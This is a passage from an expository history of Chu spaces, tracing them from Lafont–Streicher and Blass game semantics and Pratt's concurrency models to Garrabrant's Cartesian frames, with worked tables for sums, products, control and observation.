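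A simple choice of !C for tables keeps the rows of C and has a column for every function from those rows to W. The entry *Chu construction* in nLab, a wiki for category theorists, describes the two functors behind this choice. One turns a set into a table of this form, and the other recovers the set of rows from a table. This !C can be copied, because a morphism from !C to !C ⊗ !C can send each row a to (a, a). A table without the ! usually has no such morphism, which will matter for teams of agents.

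### Lafont and Streicher's games

In *Games semantics for linear logic*, Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher (1991) present Chu spaces over a set as games. They define a game as a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an "evaluation bracket", which assigns a value to each strategy paired with each co-strategy. If the values lie in a set W, this is the definition of a Chu space over W. Lafont and Streicher also call strategies "vectors" and co-strategies "forms", as in linear algebra.

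They call the semantics naive and offer it as a common generalization of finite-dimensional vector spaces, topological spaces and coherence spaces. Girard used coherence spaces as his model in 1987. Each comes from a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A strategy is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and a co-strategy is a set of points with no two joined. A strategy and a co-strategy can share at most one point, since two shared points would have to be both joined and not joined. The bracket can therefore be 1 if they share a point and 0 if they don't.

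Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two games in which Player picks strategies and Opponent picks co-strategies. Negation swaps the roles of Player and Opponent and leaves the entries unchanged. The definition doesn't designate any outcome as a win for either side.

In C & D, Opponent decides which game they play and picks a co-strategy for it. Player must prepare a strategy for each game, though only one is used. In C ⊕ D, Player decides which game they play, and Opponent must have a co-strategy ready for each. This matches the café example if the café is Player and the customer is Opponent.

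With the multiplicatives, both games count. In C ⊗ D, Player picks a strategy for each game. Opponent picks a pair of functions, as in Barr's tensor, which determine his co-strategy in each game from Player's strategy in the other and always give the two games the same outcome. In C ⅋ D, Player picks the functions and Opponent picks a co-strategy for each game. Since C ⊸ D is C* ⅋ D, Player takes Opponent's role in C and keeps his own in D.

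In Q ⅋ Q, Player and Opponent play the number-matching game Q on two boards at once. Player's only strategies are the two pairs of functions that survived in Q ⊗ Q. He can pick on each board the number that Opponent picks on the other, or he can pick the opposite of that number on each board. Both strategies link the boards, so Player can't treat them separately. For example, always picking 1 on both boards is not a strategy, because if Opponent picks 1 on the left board and 2 on the right, only the left board has a match.

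Lafont and Streicher's games can interpret every connective of propositional linear logic, including !. A proof of C from no premises gives a morphism from the unit 1 to C, which is a row of C, so Player has a strategy for every provable formula. The converse fails because an unprovable atomic formula can stand for Q, where Player has two strategies.

Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica categories, from the same period, have these tables as objects, but they order the outcomes and require a morphism to satisfy only a · h(f) ≤ g(a) ⋆ f.

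### Blass's games and the order of moves

Several people were connecting games with logic at this time. *Games and sequentiality* (Curien 1992), a message to other researchers, listed work by Andreas Blass, André Joyal, Thierry Coquand and others, and labelled the games of Lafont and Streicher and those of de Paiva "abstract". The label fits, since neither version has moves. In Blass's games, by contrast, two players take turns moving, and a strategy determines a player's next move from the moves so far.

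Blass began studying such games before linear logic existed, so *Resource modalities in game semantics* (2007) describes his semantics as an early predecessor of linear logic. In *Is Game Semantics Necessary?* (1993), Blass argues that a version of game semantics is already implicit in the logic and its basic intuitions.

The additives work much as they do for tables. In C ⊕ D Player begins by choosing a game, and in C & D Opponent does. With ⊗ and ⅋, both games are in play. Blass's rule for C ⊗ D is that Player moves if it is his turn in either game. When it is Opponent's turn in both, Opponent moves in one of them, and Player has to reply in that game because it is the only one where it is his turn. It is then Opponent's turn in both again, so only Opponent can switch between games. Melliès and Tabareau also describe the tensor this way in *Resource modalities in tensor logic*. In C ⅋ D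 the roles are reversed and only Player can switch. Player must win both games to win C ⊗ D but only one to win C ⅋ D.

A novice can use ⅋ to avoid losing both games against a chess master. He plays Black on the left board and White on the right, so the combined game is C ⅋ C*. By the rule for ⅋, the master has to move first, on the left. The novice opens with the same move on the right, then plays the master's reply on the left. The master is now in effect playing against himself, so unless the game is a draw, the novice wins on one board. Under the rule for ⊗, the novice would have to open on the right before the master had moved on the left, so he would have no move to copy.

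The table version of this trick is the identity morphism from C to C, which is a row of C ⊸ C. Here the novice "copies" a complete plan for a whole game in one step, without needing a rule about turns.

Blass's rule causes a problem when it is Player's turn to open both games of a tensor. After he opens one, it is still his turn in the other, so Blass has him make both opening moves at once. In *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (2013), which dates from the early 1990s, Samson Abramsky and Radha Jagadeesan call Blass's work by far the nearest precursor of their own but consider this special case central to its problems. Composition of strategies in Blass's games is not associative. If Player links three strategies in a chain, the result can depend on which two he links first, so the games and strategies don't form a category.

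*A Tale of Additives and Concurrency* attributes the "Blass problem" to excess sequentiality: the games impose an order on moves that have no inherent order. In *Concurrent Games and Full Completeness*, Abramsky and Melliès overcame the problem with games in which moves can happen independently. They proved that every suitable strategy in these games comes from a proof in the multiplicative and additive parts of linear logic.

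Tables avoid the problem because they have no turns, but they also lose information that Blass's games keep. Suppose Opponent lays down a red or a black card, and Player, having seen it, calls a colour. The outcome is 1 if the call matches the card. Player has four strategies:

| | red card | black card |
|---|---|---|
| call red | 1 | 0 |
| call black | 0 | 1 |
| call the colour of the card | 1 | 1 |
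| call the other colour | 0 | 0 |

If Player instead moves first, he writes one of these four instructions on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. Opponent then lays down a card, and a referee opens the envelope and carries out the instruction. Every entry in the table stays the same.

In Blass's semantics these are different games. With two copies of the card game under ⊗, Opponent moves first and chooses which copy to play in, whereas with two copies of the envelope game, Player moves first and the troublesome double move arises. The tensor of tables is the same in both cases because the original tables are identical. Richer outcomes, such as entries that record the order of events, would distinguish the original games. But ⊗ and ⅋ only compare entries for equality, so even a full history in every entry wouldn't affect whose turn it is.

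## Pratt's Chu spaces as concurrent processes, 1993 to 2003

Two processes are concurrent when neither has to wait for the other, such as a printer and a web browser running on the same computer. A model that puts all their steps into one sequence adds an order that the system lacks. Vaughan Pratt and Vineet Gupta, computer scientists at Stanford, described concurrent processes using Chu spaces, which are tables with no order of moves.

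In the *Preface* to a journal volume on Chu spaces, de Paiva and Pratt (2006) trace the idea to 1992, when Pratt and Gupta converted an existing model of concurrency into Chu spaces over {0, 1}. Their work, published in 1993, became the basis of Gupta's thesis, *Chu Spaces: A Model of Concurrency* (1994). Barr had suggested the name "Chu space" by email, according to *Recent papers relevant to linear logic*, a list of papers from this period. In a 1996 announcement, *Reorg of half of Boole.Stanford.EDU*, Pratt counted about fifty papers by his group over ten years, about a third of them on Chu spaces.

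### Events and states

Each row of a process table is an event, and each column is a possible state of the process. The entry is 1 if the event has happened in that state and 0 if it hasn't. As the process runs, it moves from column to column, and an event's entry can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

Suppose a customer at the café has two coins and may buy a tea, a cake, or both. The two purchases are independent events:

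| two coins | nothing yet | tea only | cake only | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buys tea | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| buys cake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If she has only one coin, the purchases conflict, and the last column disappears:

| one coin | nothing yet | tea only | cake only |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys tea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| buys cake | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she has two coins but the café sells cake only to people who have already bought tea, the "cake only" column disappears instead. With a for the tea and b for the cake, Pratt writes the independent process as a ∥ b, the sequence as ab, and the conflicting process as a + b, where + is not the categorical sum ⊕.

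Pratt's *Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time* (2003) allows any set of columns, so a table can express rules more complicated than order and conflict. In one example, a shopper with a dollar wants both a candy and a pen, but can't buy both until she gets a second dollar. This process has three events and seven states, which are all the combinations except the one where she has bought both items without getting the second dollar. The earliest event structures, an older model of concurrency, could only put one event before another or make two events incompatible, so they couldn't describe a conflict that ends.

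A morphism between processes maps events to events so that every state of the second process, read back through the map, is a state of the first. Mapping each purchase to itself gives a morphism from the two-coin table to the one-coin table, but not in the other direction, because the one-coin table has no "both" column. If these tables were frames, the agent with fewer columns would be at least as strong as the other, because it would have fewer environments to prepare for. As processes, the table with fewer columns describes a customer who has one coin instead of two and so can't make both purchases.

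### Sum as running side by side

The table for a process with one event has a single row, with entries 0 and 1. The categorical sum of two such tables has both rows and a column for every pair of states, so it is the two-coin table above.

More generally, C ⊕ D describes two processes that run side by side without interacting. If a bus may or may not arrive while the customer decides how to spend her only coin, the combined process has 2 × 3 = 6 states, because neither process restricts the other.

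The sum assumes that the processes have no events in common. In his 2003 paper, Pratt drops this assumption and combines processes by matching the events they share. If two processes have the same events, the combined process has only the states that both allow. Running a process alongside itself then changes nothing, whereas C ⊕ C has two copies of every row. Whoever builds the table has to know whether two rows with the same label stand for one event or two.

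### Tensor as one process flowing through another

Pratt calls the tensor of two processes their orthocurrence. In his standard example, trains a and b pass through stations c and d on a single track. Someone standing at a station sees the process ab, in which a passes before b, while a passenger sees the process cd, in which c comes before d. The four events of ab ⊗ cd are the visits of each train to each station.

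To find the states, draw a grid with a row for each train and a column for each station, and write 1 in a square if that visit has happened. There are 16 ways to fill the grid. Each row must be a state of cd, so it can read 00, 10 or 11 but not 01, because no train reaches d before c. Each column must be a state of ab for the same reason. Pratt compares this to a crossword with one dictionary for the words across and another for the words down. Six grids satisfy both dictionaries, and they become the columns of the tensor:

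| ab ⊗ cd | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a visits c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a visits d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b visits c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b visits d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Train a reaches c first. Then a reaches d and b reaches c, in either order. Train b reaches d last.

Barr's formula gives these same columns as pairs of functions. One function assigns to each train the state of the stations as seen from that train, and the other assigns to each station the state of the trains as seen from that station. There are nine functions of each kind, so there are 81 pairs, but in only six pairs do the two functions agree on every visit. This matching condition makes the local views consistent, so no observer has to see the whole line.

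Some of Pratt's other examples use conflict instead of order. In (a + b) ⊗ (c + d), a and b are pigeons and c and d are holes. Each pigeon can be in at most one hole, and each hole can hold at most one pigeon. This leaves seven states: one with no pigeon placed, four with one placed, and two with both placed in different holes. If a hole can hold both pigeons, the process is (a ∥ b) ⊗ (c + d), which has nine states because each pigeon can independently be in c, in d, or in neither.

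### The same algebra with agents

The two-coin table can also be read as a frame. Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes, each of which may contain a prize. The rows are the boxes she can open, the columns are the four ways of filling them, and the entry is 1 if she finds a prize. This is the sum of two frames with one box each. She chooses one row, and the other row shows what she would have found. In the process reading, both rows matter together because the customer can buy both the tea and the cake.

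The tensor's meaning changes in a similar way. In the train table, the four rows are visits that all eventually happen. For a team, each row is instead a pair of options, one for each member, and the team carries out only one pair. Suppose the first member's option a succeeds whenever b would, and the second member's option c succeeds whenever d would. Then the six columns are all the patterns of joint success in which switching from b to a, or from d to c, never turns success into failure.

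| | Processes | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Row | an event | an option |
| Column | a state | a way the environment might be |
| C ⊕ D | both processes run, without interacting | the agent chooses which frame to act in |
| C ⊗ D | one process flows through the other | two agents act as a team |

"Both at once" means ⊕ for Pratt's independent processes and ⊗ for a team. The algebra doesn't determine which operation fits a given situation. That depends on what a row stands for and whether the rows are alternatives or can all occur.

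Even the word "choice" refers to different operations. Pratt's a + b keeps the rows of both processes and places their columns side by side, with zeros for all the events of the process that is not running. This operation is neither ⊕ nor &. It requires an entry, 0, that means "has not happened", whereas sum and tensor treat the entries as arbitrary labels.

### What two values leave out

With only the values 0 and 1, a customer who can buy tea and cake at the same time has the same table as one who must finish one purchase before starting the other, because both can pass through all four states. Pratt distinguishes them by adding a third value for an event in progress. The first customer then has 3 × 3 = 9 states, while the second has eight, because she can't be in the middle of both purchases. Pratt pictures the first process as a solid square, with the four original states at its corners,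 and the second as the boundary of that square.

A fourth value, for a cancelled event, records when someone makes a choice. Suppose a customer pays and then receives either tea or cake, and she may choose between them before or after paying. With only the values 0 and 1, both processes have the same four states: nothing has happened, she has only paid, she has paid and received tea, or she has paid and received cake. If choosing one item cancels the other, only the customer who chooses after paying has a state in which she has paid and both items are still possible. Pratt calls the later choice more prudent, since an early one may commit her before she has the information she needs.

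Coarser entries can make different tables equal, as in the snack example in Garrabrant and colleagues' work. To show when an agent commits to an option, a frame must include that timing in its worlds or in options that are whole policies.

### How much mathematics fits into tables

Lafont and Streicher had already represented topological spaces, vector spaces and coherence spaces as tables. Pratt extended this to any set with relations on it. According to de Paiva and Pratt, structures whose relations have n places in total (total arity n) embed in the Chu spaces over a set with 2ⁿ elements. A group can be treated as a set with one three-place relation, xy = z, so groups embed in the Chu spaces over an eight-element set.

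For example, in the case of a set with one two-place relation, each column gives every element two bits, so each entry has four possible values. A column is allowed if, whenever x is related to y, the first bit of x or the second bit of y is 1. If the set has two elements, p and q, and the only related pair is p to q, then 12 of the 16 possible columns are allowed. The other four have 0 for both the first bit of p and the second bit of q.

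A function f between two such sets is the forward half of a morphism exactly when it preserves the relation. If f preserves the relation and x is related to y, then f(x) is related to f(y), so any column the second table allows gives x and y allowed bits when read back through f. If instead x is related to y but f(x) is not related to f(y), the second table allows the column whose first bit is 0 only at f(x) and whose second bit is 0 only at f(y). Reading this column back through f gives 0 for the first bit of x and the second bit of y, which the first table forbids.

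In *The notion of Chu space* (1997), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Pratt describes the representation as full, faithful and concrete. It is full because the tables have no additional morphisms, faithful because different maps stay different, and concrete because the rows are the original elements and the forward functions are the original maps.

Pratt also found that every small category (one whose arrows form a set) embeds in Chu spaces over that set. Each object becomes a table whose rows are the arrows into it, columns are the arrows out of it, and entries are their composites. The matching condition for morphisms follows from the associativity of composition. His lecture notes for a 1999 summer school in Coimbra, *Chu Spaces*, present partial orders, distributive lattices and other structures as tables before turning to linear logic and process algebra.

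These results show that tables and morphisms can represent very complicated structure if W is large enough, but not that every table describes something worth calling an agent. For example, the rows of a group's table are the elements of the group, which need not be options that anyone chooses between.

The embedding does not guarantee that combining tables matches combining the original structures. For example, the most general group generated by two one-element groups has one element, since their identity elements must coincide, but the sum of their tables has two rows. An agent with internal structure may raise the same problem, because ⊕ combines only the tables and is not required to preserve that structure.

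### Full completeness for the multiplicatives

Ordinary completeness means that every formula valid in the intended models has a proof. Full completeness requires every suitably uniform construction in the model to come from a proof. In *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*, Devarajan, Hughes, Pratt and a colleague (1999) proved full completeness for Chu spaces over {0, 1} and the fragment of linear logic with ⊗, ⅋, ⊸ and negation, but without units.

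Let X be a formula that can stand for any table. A proof of X ⊸ X gives a family of morphisms, one from C to C for every table C. The identity morphisms form one such family. Another uses the identity on every table except the number-matching table Q, where it swaps 1 and 2. Each member of this second family is a morphism, but no proof gives the family, because no proof treats Q differently from other tables.

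To exclude such families, Devarajan and colleagues compare tables by pairing some of their rows and some of their columns, so that the entry where a paired row meets a paired column is the same in both tables. A family is logical if its morphisms always take paired rows to paired rows and paired columns to paired columns. Let Q′ be a copy of Q whose labels 1′ and 2′ are paired with 1 and 2. The exceptional family sends 1 to 2 but 1′ to itself. Since 2 and 1′ are not paired, the family is not logical.

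The theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence between logical families and proofs in a standard form without the cut rule. For example, (X ⊗ X) ⊸ (X ⊗ X) has two proofs, one that leaves the copies of X in place and one that swaps them. So two teammates with identical frames can keep their roles or swap them, and no other transformation of the team is logical across all tables. The formula X ⊸ (X ⊗ X) has no proof, so no logical transformation turns an arbitrary agent into a team of two copies of itself.

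Pratt had earlier tried dinaturality, a weaker uniformity condition. It worked for formulas in which each variable occurs once positively and once negatively, but he found a family for (X ⊸ X) ⊸ (X ⊸ X) that satisfied the condition without coming from any proof.

The 1999 proof starts from a similar theorem for coherence spaces and then simulates each table with a coherence space. The points of the space are the table's rows, its columns, and its entries equal to 1. Each row or column becomes the set containing itself and the 1s in it. A row's set and a column's set share one point if the entry where they cross is 1, and none if it is 0.

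The theorem for coherence spaces includes an extra rule, MIX, which infers C ⅋ D from C ⊗ D. The proof then rules out MIX for tables and extends the result from simple formulas, in which ⅋ joins blocks built with ⊗, to all formulas. There is also a direct way to see why MIX fails. If C is ⊥ and D is 1, then C ⊗ D is isomorphic to ⊥ and C ⅋ D to 1, so MIX would require a morphism from ⊥ to 1. The agent of ⊥ can guarantee any world, while the bystander of 1 can't guarantee either world when there are two. Since morphisms preserve guarantees, no such morphism exists.

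The theorem limits what anyone can do with teams without knowing their members. Particular agents may have further morphisms. For instance, the button frame has one to the doomed frame Z, although no proof leads from one arbitrary frame to another. The theorem also covers only two worlds, too few to record Jack's and Kate's separate votes, and omits the additives ⊕ and &. De Paiva and Pratt recount that attempts to include them in 2000 were hindered by the lack of a satisfactory notion of proof net, the diagram used to identify proofs that differ only in the order of their steps. Dominic Hughes and Rob van Glabbeek supplied such a notion in 2003.

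### Information, mind and body

Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman, in their book *Information Flow* (1997), arrived independently at the same tables, with particular things, or tokens, on one side and the types that classify them on the other. Johan van Benthem took up both their work and Pratt's in *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, which treats two-valued tables as models for a logical language with separate variables for rows and columns. According to de Paiva and Pratt's summary, he found that the statements that morphisms preserve are those that use "for all" for one side of the table and "there exists" for the other.

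"There is an option that succeeds in every environment" has this form, so morphisms preserve it. "There are two options and an environment in which they lead to different outcomes" uses "there exists" for both options and environments, and the morphism from the button frame to Z does not preserve it.

Pratt came closest to a theory of agents in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995). Descartes held that mind and body are fundamentally different, which left him to explain how either could affect the other. Pratt's proposed answer was a Chu space, a table whose rows are the events of a body and whose columns are the states of a mind. The table represents their interaction. Mind and body need not be made of the same substance, since each entry relates one event directly to one state, and complex interactions are built from these simple ones. Pratt was willing to apply the scheme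 to newts, electrons and pet rocks. In 2006, de Paiva and Pratt called the topic "perhaps more appropriate for philosophers than programmers".

Pratt's proposal, like the later Cartesian frames, joins two unlike sides through a table. But his two sides, mind and body, are aspects of one thing, whereas a frame puts the agent's mind and body together in the rows and uses the columns to describe everything outside them. His rows are also events that can all happen, while a frame's rows are options, of which the agent takes only one.

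## Cartesian frames in 2020, with sum and product as choices between agents

AI theorists usually describe an agent and its environment as two separate systems with a fixed boundary between them. The agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back observations. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, has this form. In *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Abram Demski had objected that real agents are part of the world they act on, whereas AIXI is separate from its environment, like a Cartesian soul.

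In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, published in October 2020, Garrabrant kept the boundary between agent and environment but allowed a theorist to draw it in many places. The theorist starts with a set W of worlds, and each frame over W is one way to split the world into an agent and everything else. Garrabrant objected that models with a single fixed boundary assume a particular division of the world into variables and handle overlapping agents poorly. Game theorists, for example, list the players at the start and have no way to make one player part of another.

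The category Chu(W), the dual, and the operations and their symbols came from existing mathematics, and Garrabrant says that much of his second post is standard. He added the interpretation in terms of agents and the questions that come with it, such as what an agent can bring about and what it can respond to.

Garrabrant planned to answer these questions by combining two models. Judea Pearl's work on causality starts from a joint probability distribution over many variables and infers which variables cause which others. Game theorists describe a game either as a tree, which shows who moves when and what they know when they move, or as a table of complete strategies. Converting the tree to the table is easy, but Garrabrant wanted to do the reverse and recover time and knowledge from the pattern of entries in an unlabelled table. This isn't always possible, because the card game and the envelope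 game, in which Player either sees the card or seals an instruction beforehand, have different trees but the same table.

### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Let S be a set of worlds, such as the worlds in which the party takes place. The agent of a frame C = (A, E, ·) can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S:

there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.

The agent can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S. An agent that can both ensure S and prevent S controls S.

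In the voting example, Jack controls his own vote. He ensures {yy, yn} by voting for the party and prevents it by voting against. If the party needs both votes, he can prevent it but can't ensure it, so he doesn't control whether it happens. Similarly, in the button game, each player can ensure that the Earth is destroyed but neither can ensure that it survives, so neither controls whether it survives.

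These notions replace the outputs of the two-box model. A theorist who works with outputs has to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. Working with control removes this choice, because the speaker can control both.

An agent can also lose all control while keeping the same options. In Garrabrant's umbrella example, the worlds are ur, us, nr and ns, where u or n records whether the agent has an umbrella and r or s records rain or sun. The agent controls whether it has the umbrella. Adding a column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born puts the entry m in every row, so the agent can no longer ensure {ur, us}. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which amounts to carrying an umbrella unless there is a meteor, but it can't prevent that set. It therefore no longer controls anything.

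### A morphism as an interface and as a measure of strength

Garrabrant interprets a morphism from C to D as an interface through which C's agent can play D's game, and the morphism's existence as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* builds a new frame from a morphism (g, h) from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆). The new frame has C's rows and D's columns, so it pairs C's agent with D's environment. Its entry in row a and column f is a · h(f), which equals g(a) ⋆ f. The original morphism is the composite of a morphism from C to the new frame, which changes only the columns, and a morphism from the new frame to D, which changes only the rows.

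The driver's case shows the two steps. One morphism goes from her first frame, with two roads and three weathers, to her last, with three roads and two weathers. The frame in between has two roads and two weathers. It describes a driver who has heard the forecast but doesn't know about the country road:

| | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|
| seaside | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 |

Apart from duplicates, every morphism first removes columns and then adds rows. The second reading is also based on this, since D's agent has fewer environments to worry about and more options to choose from. Garrabrant grants that a missing column could have been good for the agent, but points to zero-sum games, where the opponent wants the worst outcome for the agent and so losing one of the opponent's columns can only help the agent.

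The strength reading depends on more than what the two agents can ensure. The player in the number-matching table Q, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), can ensure only the trivial set {0, 1}, as can the bystander in the frame 1, whose single row is (0, 1). But there is no morphism from Q to 1, because h would have to send the bystander's column 1 to a column of Q where both rows give 1, and Q has none. Unlike the bystander, the player in Q has two options that can't both fail.

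Garrabrant's handshake example raises another problem for reading morphisms as comparisons of strength. Two people shake hands only if both offer, so the table is the button frame with a handshake in place of survival. As with the button frame and the doomed frame Z, morphisms run both ways between this frame and one where no handshake is possible. Yet the handshake frame has no duplicate rows or columns to merge, so the two frames aren't equivalent. Garrabrant concludes that his phrase "at least as strong" conflates two notions, having more options and facing fewer environments, which often agree but can differ. The comparison ignores the possibility of a handshake because none of the agent's options guarantees one. This is a real limitation for studying joint agents, who achieve much of what they do only because somebody else cooperates.

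### The sum, where the agent chooses

For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the sum is

C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄),

where A ⊔ B contains a separate copy of every option of C and every option of D. The entry a ⋄ (e, f) is a · e if a comes from A, and a ⋆ f if a comes from B.

In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca is sitting at a chessboard. One agent, Rebecca the chess player, is considering which opening to use. The other, Rebecca the eater, is thinking of putting her plate on the board and having lunch. Their sum is a Rebecca who can choose any chess move or any way of having lunch, so she can also decide whether to play chess at all.

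For the button game, suppose that someone can take over from either player, while the other goes on acting independently. The columns of P ⊕ P record what each player would do if left alone:

| P ⊕ P | both would press | only the second would | only the first would | neither would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace the first and press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| replace the first and refrain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
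| replace the second and press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| replace the second and refrain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and third rows are identical, because pressing destroys the Earth from either seat. Merging them leaves a table with three rows and four columns. The newcomer can stop one player from pressing, but she can't save the Earth if both would press.

The table suggests an order of moves in which the agent first picks a frame. The environment then responds to that choice, since a column (e, f) contains one response for each frame. At the same time, the agent picks an option within the frame without seeing the response. Here the two responses come from different people. If a single opponent gave both and couldn't see which frame the agent had picked, he couldn't make the responses in some columns. Pratt used the same table for two processes running side by side, but in his reading all the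 rows can happen.

### Why the sum is a coproduct

The sum of C and D is their coproduct. It comes with a morphism from C and a morphism from D, and for any other frame with such a pair of morphisms, there is exactly one compatible morphism from the sum to that frame.

The morphism from C to C ⊕ D sends each option a to itself and each column (e, f) back to e. It satisfies the matching condition because a · e = a ⋄ (e, f). The morphism from D works the same way but sends (e, f) back to f.

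Now take any frame X = (M, N, •) with a morphism (g₀, h₀) from C and a morphism (g₁, h₁) from D. To define a morphism (g, h) from C ⊕ D to X, let g apply g₀ to the options from A and g₁ to the options from B, and let

h(n) = (h₀(n), h₁(n)).

For an option a from A, the entry a ⋄ h(n) is a · h₀(n), which equals g₀(a) • n because (g₀, h₀) is a morphism. The same argument works for options from B, so (g, h) is a morphism. It is unique because composing it with the morphism from C must give (g₀, h₀), which determines g on A and the first coordinate of h. In the same way, the morphism from D determines g on B and the second coordinate of h.

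The agent of C ⊕ D is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both C's agent and D's agent. The unit 0, which has one column and no rows, has exactly one morphism to every frame, so an agent with no options is at most as strong as any other.

The coproduct also gives a way to describe control. Let 1_S be the frame with one row and a column for each world in S, where each column's entry is that world. Like a morphism from the unit 1, a morphism from 1_S to C picks a row of C, but the whole row must lie in S. Such a morphism therefore exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S. Garrabrant (2020) used this in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* to define ensuring without mentioning rows. Let T be the set of worlds outside S. Since a morphism from a coproduct amounts to a pair of morphisms, one from each frame, C's agent controls S exactly when there is a morphism to C from the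 coproduct of 1_S and 1_T.

In a comment on that post, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample to Garrabrant's claim that a sum controls only what one of its two parts controls. A simple case shows how the claim fails. Suppose a government has one envoy who always signs treaties and another who never does. Neither envoy has a choice, so neither controls whether a treaty gets signed, but whoever picks the envoy does.

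### The product, where the environment chooses

The product exchanges the roles of rows and columns:

C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄).

The agent chooses a pair (a, b), with one option for each frame. The entry in column e is a · e if e comes from E, and b ⋆ e if e comes from F.

In the button game, somebody else now decides which player the newcomer will replace. Her rows are plans for both cases:

| P & P | replaces the first, second presses | replaces the first, second refrains | replaces the second, first presses | replaces the second, first refrains |
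|---|---|---|---|---|
| press in either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| press only if replacing the first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| press only if replacing the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| refrain in either case | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This time the first and third columns are duplicates, since both contain only zeros. Merging them leaves four rows and three columns. Since P is its own transpose, this table is the transpose of the one for P ⊕ P.

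Here the environment first picks the frame. The agent sees which one it picked, and then the agent chooses an option and the environment chooses a column within that frame at the same time.

The operation & is the categorical product because ⊕ is the coproduct and the definitions give C & D = (C* ⊕ D*)*. Transposing reverses morphisms, so a morphism from X to C & D is the same thing as a morphism from C* ⊕ D* to X*. This is a pair of morphisms, one from C* to X* and one from D* to X*, and transposing them gives morphisms from X to C and from X to D. So the agent of C & D is the strongest agent that is no stronger than C's agent or D's. The unit ⊤, which has one row and no columns, receives exactly one morphism from every frame. Its agent faces no possible environments and counts as the strongest of all.

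### Observing which frame applies

A product is also Garrabrant's model of an agent that learns something before it acts. Take one frame in which it is raining and another in which it is sunny. Each has a single column and two rows, for carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home. Their product is

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry in rain, carry in sun | ur | us |
| leave in rain, leave in sun | nr | ns |
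| carry in rain, leave in sun | ur | ns |
| leave in rain, carry in sun | nr | us |

This is the frame of someone who looks out of the window before deciding. The table doesn't determine which rows are her basic options and which are policies built from them. We can treat the first two rows as the options and the last two as policies, or we can start with "match the rain" and "match the sun" and treat always carrying the umbrella as a policy that switches between those two.

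In general, the agent of C can observe S if it can make its choice depend on S. For every pair of rows a₀ and a₁, there must be a row a such that, for every column e,

if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, and if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

With S = {ur, nr}, the agent in the table above can observe whether it is raining. An agent with only the first two rows can't, because it has no way to carry the umbrella exactly when it rains.

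It follows that if an agent can observe S, no column contains both worlds in S and worlds outside S. Suppose instead that in column e, row a₀ gives a world outside S and row a₁ gives a world inside it. Let a be the conditional row. If a · e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which isn't in S. If a · e is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory.

So an agent with at least one possible environment can't observe anything it controls. If one row ensures S and another prevents it, every column contains worlds both inside and outside S. Giving an agent more options can even take away its ability to observe something. Suppose the agent with the umbrella gets a fifth option, to carry the umbrella and seed the clouds so that it rains in any case. The "sun" column then contains ur alongside us and ns, and the agent can no longer observe whether it rains. Garrabrant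 sees a hint of time here, since whatever an agent observes seems to come before whatever it controls.

*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a glossary of the series, defines S as observable in C if C ≃ C₀ & C₁, where every entry of C₀ is in S and every entry of C₁ is outside it. For a frame with at least one row, this agrees with the definition by conditional rows. If the agent in a product has the rows (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁), it also has (a₀, b₁), which matches the first row on the columns from C₀ and the second on the columns from C₁. For the converse, each column of C lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so we can split the columns into two tables, keeping all the rows in both. Each row of their product combines two rows of C, and C already has a row with the same entries because its agent can observe S. So C and the product differ only in duplicate rows.

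The meteor can be written as a third frame, with one row, one column and the entry m. Taking the product with it adds the meteor's column to the umbrella table. By the definition, the agent can then observe whether the meteor strikes, even though the agent is never born if it does. The agent has nothing to choose in that column, so every policy that depends on the meteor is trivially available. A bystander with a single row also has nothing to choose, so it can observe everything. Jack and Kate, treated as one agent, control everything, so they can observe only what is settled in advance.

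"Observe" is therefore a technical term for being able to act conditionally. A player who seals an instruction before the card appears counts as observing its colour if the worlds record the colour. The newcomer in P & P can plan according to which player she replaces, but the worlds 0 and 1 don't record whom she replaced, so no set of worlds represents what she has learned. If the worlds also recorded this, the set of worlds where she replaces the first player would be observable.

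### Does either operation make a group?

Both operations combine two agents into one, but the result is not a group in any ordinary sense. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a mining robot, a drilling robot and an AI supervisor that can override them. With ⊕, the supervisor decides which robot to take over, while with & the decision is made by something in the supervisor's environment, such as a human operator. In both cases the other robot keeps running on its own.

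The definitions limit what such a supervisor can achieve. Every row of C ⊕ D repeats the entries of one row of C or D, so as long as both environments are nonempty, the sum's agent can ensure only what C's agent or D's agent could ensure alone. A row (a, b) of C & D lies inside S only if both a's row and b's row do, so the product's agent can ensure only what C's agent and D's agent could each ensure alone.

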